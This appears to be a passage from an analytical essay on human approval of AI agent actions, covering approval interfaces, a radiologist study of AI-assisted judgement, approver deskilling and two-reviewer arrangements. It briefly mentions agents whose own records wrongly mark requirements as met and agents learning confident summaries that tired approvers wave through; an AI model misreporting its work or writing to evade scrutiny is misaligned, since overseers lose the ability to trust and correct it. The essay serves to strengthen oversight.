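The green ticks may explain part of this. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. This made the agent's account quicker to read, but the interface didn't check it. By contrast, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused many more unsafe requests when the prompt showed the file's history and the user's original restriction. An approval screen probably helps most when it adds facts the agent didn't supply.

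### Dividing cases between people and AI

If people are bad at combining an AI's judgement with their own, it may be better for either the person or the AI to decide each case alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never seen. The combined opinion of five experienced specialists served as the correct answer.

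The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own answers towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did bring their answers 4% closer to the specialists'.

The average hid two opposite effects. The AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence properly would not do worse on average for having more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the errors in reasoning. Their model is roughly:

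log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI

The log-odds measure how likely the radiologist thinks the disease is. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only where it added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion.

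The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image raises a radiologist's estimate of disease from 20% to 50%, and the AI then gives a warning based entirely on the same shadow. The estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts the warning as new evidence of equal strength would raise it to 80%, and one who gives the warning only a quarter of that weight would still reach about 59%.

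Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone, when it is confident, or to a radiologist alone, when it is not. If missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

The conclusion holds only if people keep making the same errors. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, so training that taught them to do this could matter. The participants had already watched a video, looked at 50 examples of the AI's output and answered comprehension questions, so a short introduction was not enough to prevent the errors. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether longer training or more experience would be.

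Such training would teach approvers to ask what the check's verdict was based on. Suppose the check blocks a deletion because it affects 4,000 customer records, and the approver was already worried about that number. The block then adds little reason to refuse. But if the approver knows that some of those customers have just paid, that should count heavily, because the check didn't use that information.

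The radiology results also suggest involving a person when the AI is unsure, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, rather than after a certain number of blocked actions, as Claude Code does. The software could also record the approver's judgement before showing the check's, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to keep people from anchoring on a machine's answer.

The radiologists used an image classifier that gave probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to generative AI. Their division of work also depends on people doing better than the AI when it is uncertain. The radiologists did, but Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the check had allowed. Before routing uncertain requests to people, a company should test whether its approvers judge such requests better than the check does.

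### Fewer approvals and less practice

Handing routine work to software may also make people worse at the work that remains. Mitchell and colleagues recount that the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and knows about what is going on. When the system fails, the operator has to take over with rusty skills.

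Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." A developer who lets an agent write most of the code gradually becomes less familiar with it but still has to judge whether the agent's next change is safe. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also see a risk of a feedback loop. If AI companies train agents on people's approvals, tired approvers may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

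The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking automation to weaker critical thinking, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. Writing an essay is very different from approving a deletion, and less connectivity during an easier task doesn't prove that someone has lost an ability. A better test would follow approvers for a year and measure whether their catch rates fell.

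Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. That makes an approver's job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. They respond more convincingly to the claim that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but point out that people still need skill to evaluate an explanation, and that no interface can fully make up for fatigue or lack of expertise.

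If automated review cut interruptions from 720 to three, as in OpenAI's figures, someone who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer about two a week. If each old prompt took ten seconds, the approver could spend 40 minutes on each remaining one without working any longer. Skill would matter much more because the approver would have time to use it.

But the approver would see only about 100 requests a year. Even if one in 20 were harmful, that would be five a year, too few for the approver to learn from or for the employer to judge the approver's skill. Planting one test in every 100 requests would give the approver only about one test a year. The employer would have to provide practice separately, for instance in a simulator, and have approvers regularly do the underlying work without an agent.

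Another option is to send the remaining requests to a few people. If 50 developers each produced two requests a week, three trained approvers could share the total of about 100, at roughly 35 each. The company would train three people instead of 50, and they would get far more practice. They would also have less reason than the developers to want every task finished, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the two roles.

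The drawback is that these approvers wouldn't know what the developer had in mind, which the automated checks in AmPermBench also didn't know. They would often have to ask while the developer waited. The delay is probably worthwhile for a change to a live customer database, but it would waste time for a change to a test copy.

### A second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having a second person check decisions about consequential actions. The benefit depends on how good both reviewers are. The table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, that either reviewer can refuse an action, and that training raises a reviewer's catch rate from 14% to 40% without changing the false alarm rate, which is optimistic.

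| Arrangement | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained reviewer | 14% | 3% |
| Two untrained reviewers | 26% | 6% |
| One trained reviewer | 40% | 3% |
| Two trained reviewers | 64% | 6% |

On these assumptions, training one reviewer achieves more than adding a second untrained reviewer, and causes fewer needless refusals. A second reviewer adds 12 percentage points when both are untrained and 24 when both are trained, so adding one works better alongside training than as a replacement for it.

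In practice, reviewers make some of the same mistakes, as the testers and the automated check did in Anthropic's experiment. Two people with the same training and the same screen might share even more mistakes, and each may read less carefully because they expect the other to catch any problem.

The employer can make the reviews more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and giving each a different thing to check. One could compare the command with the database, and the other could ask the person who requested the work what they wanted deleted.

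Carefully reviewing every request twice would take too long. At ten minutes each, a second review of all 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take 120 hours. A second review of only the three requests that automated review left for a person would take half an hour.
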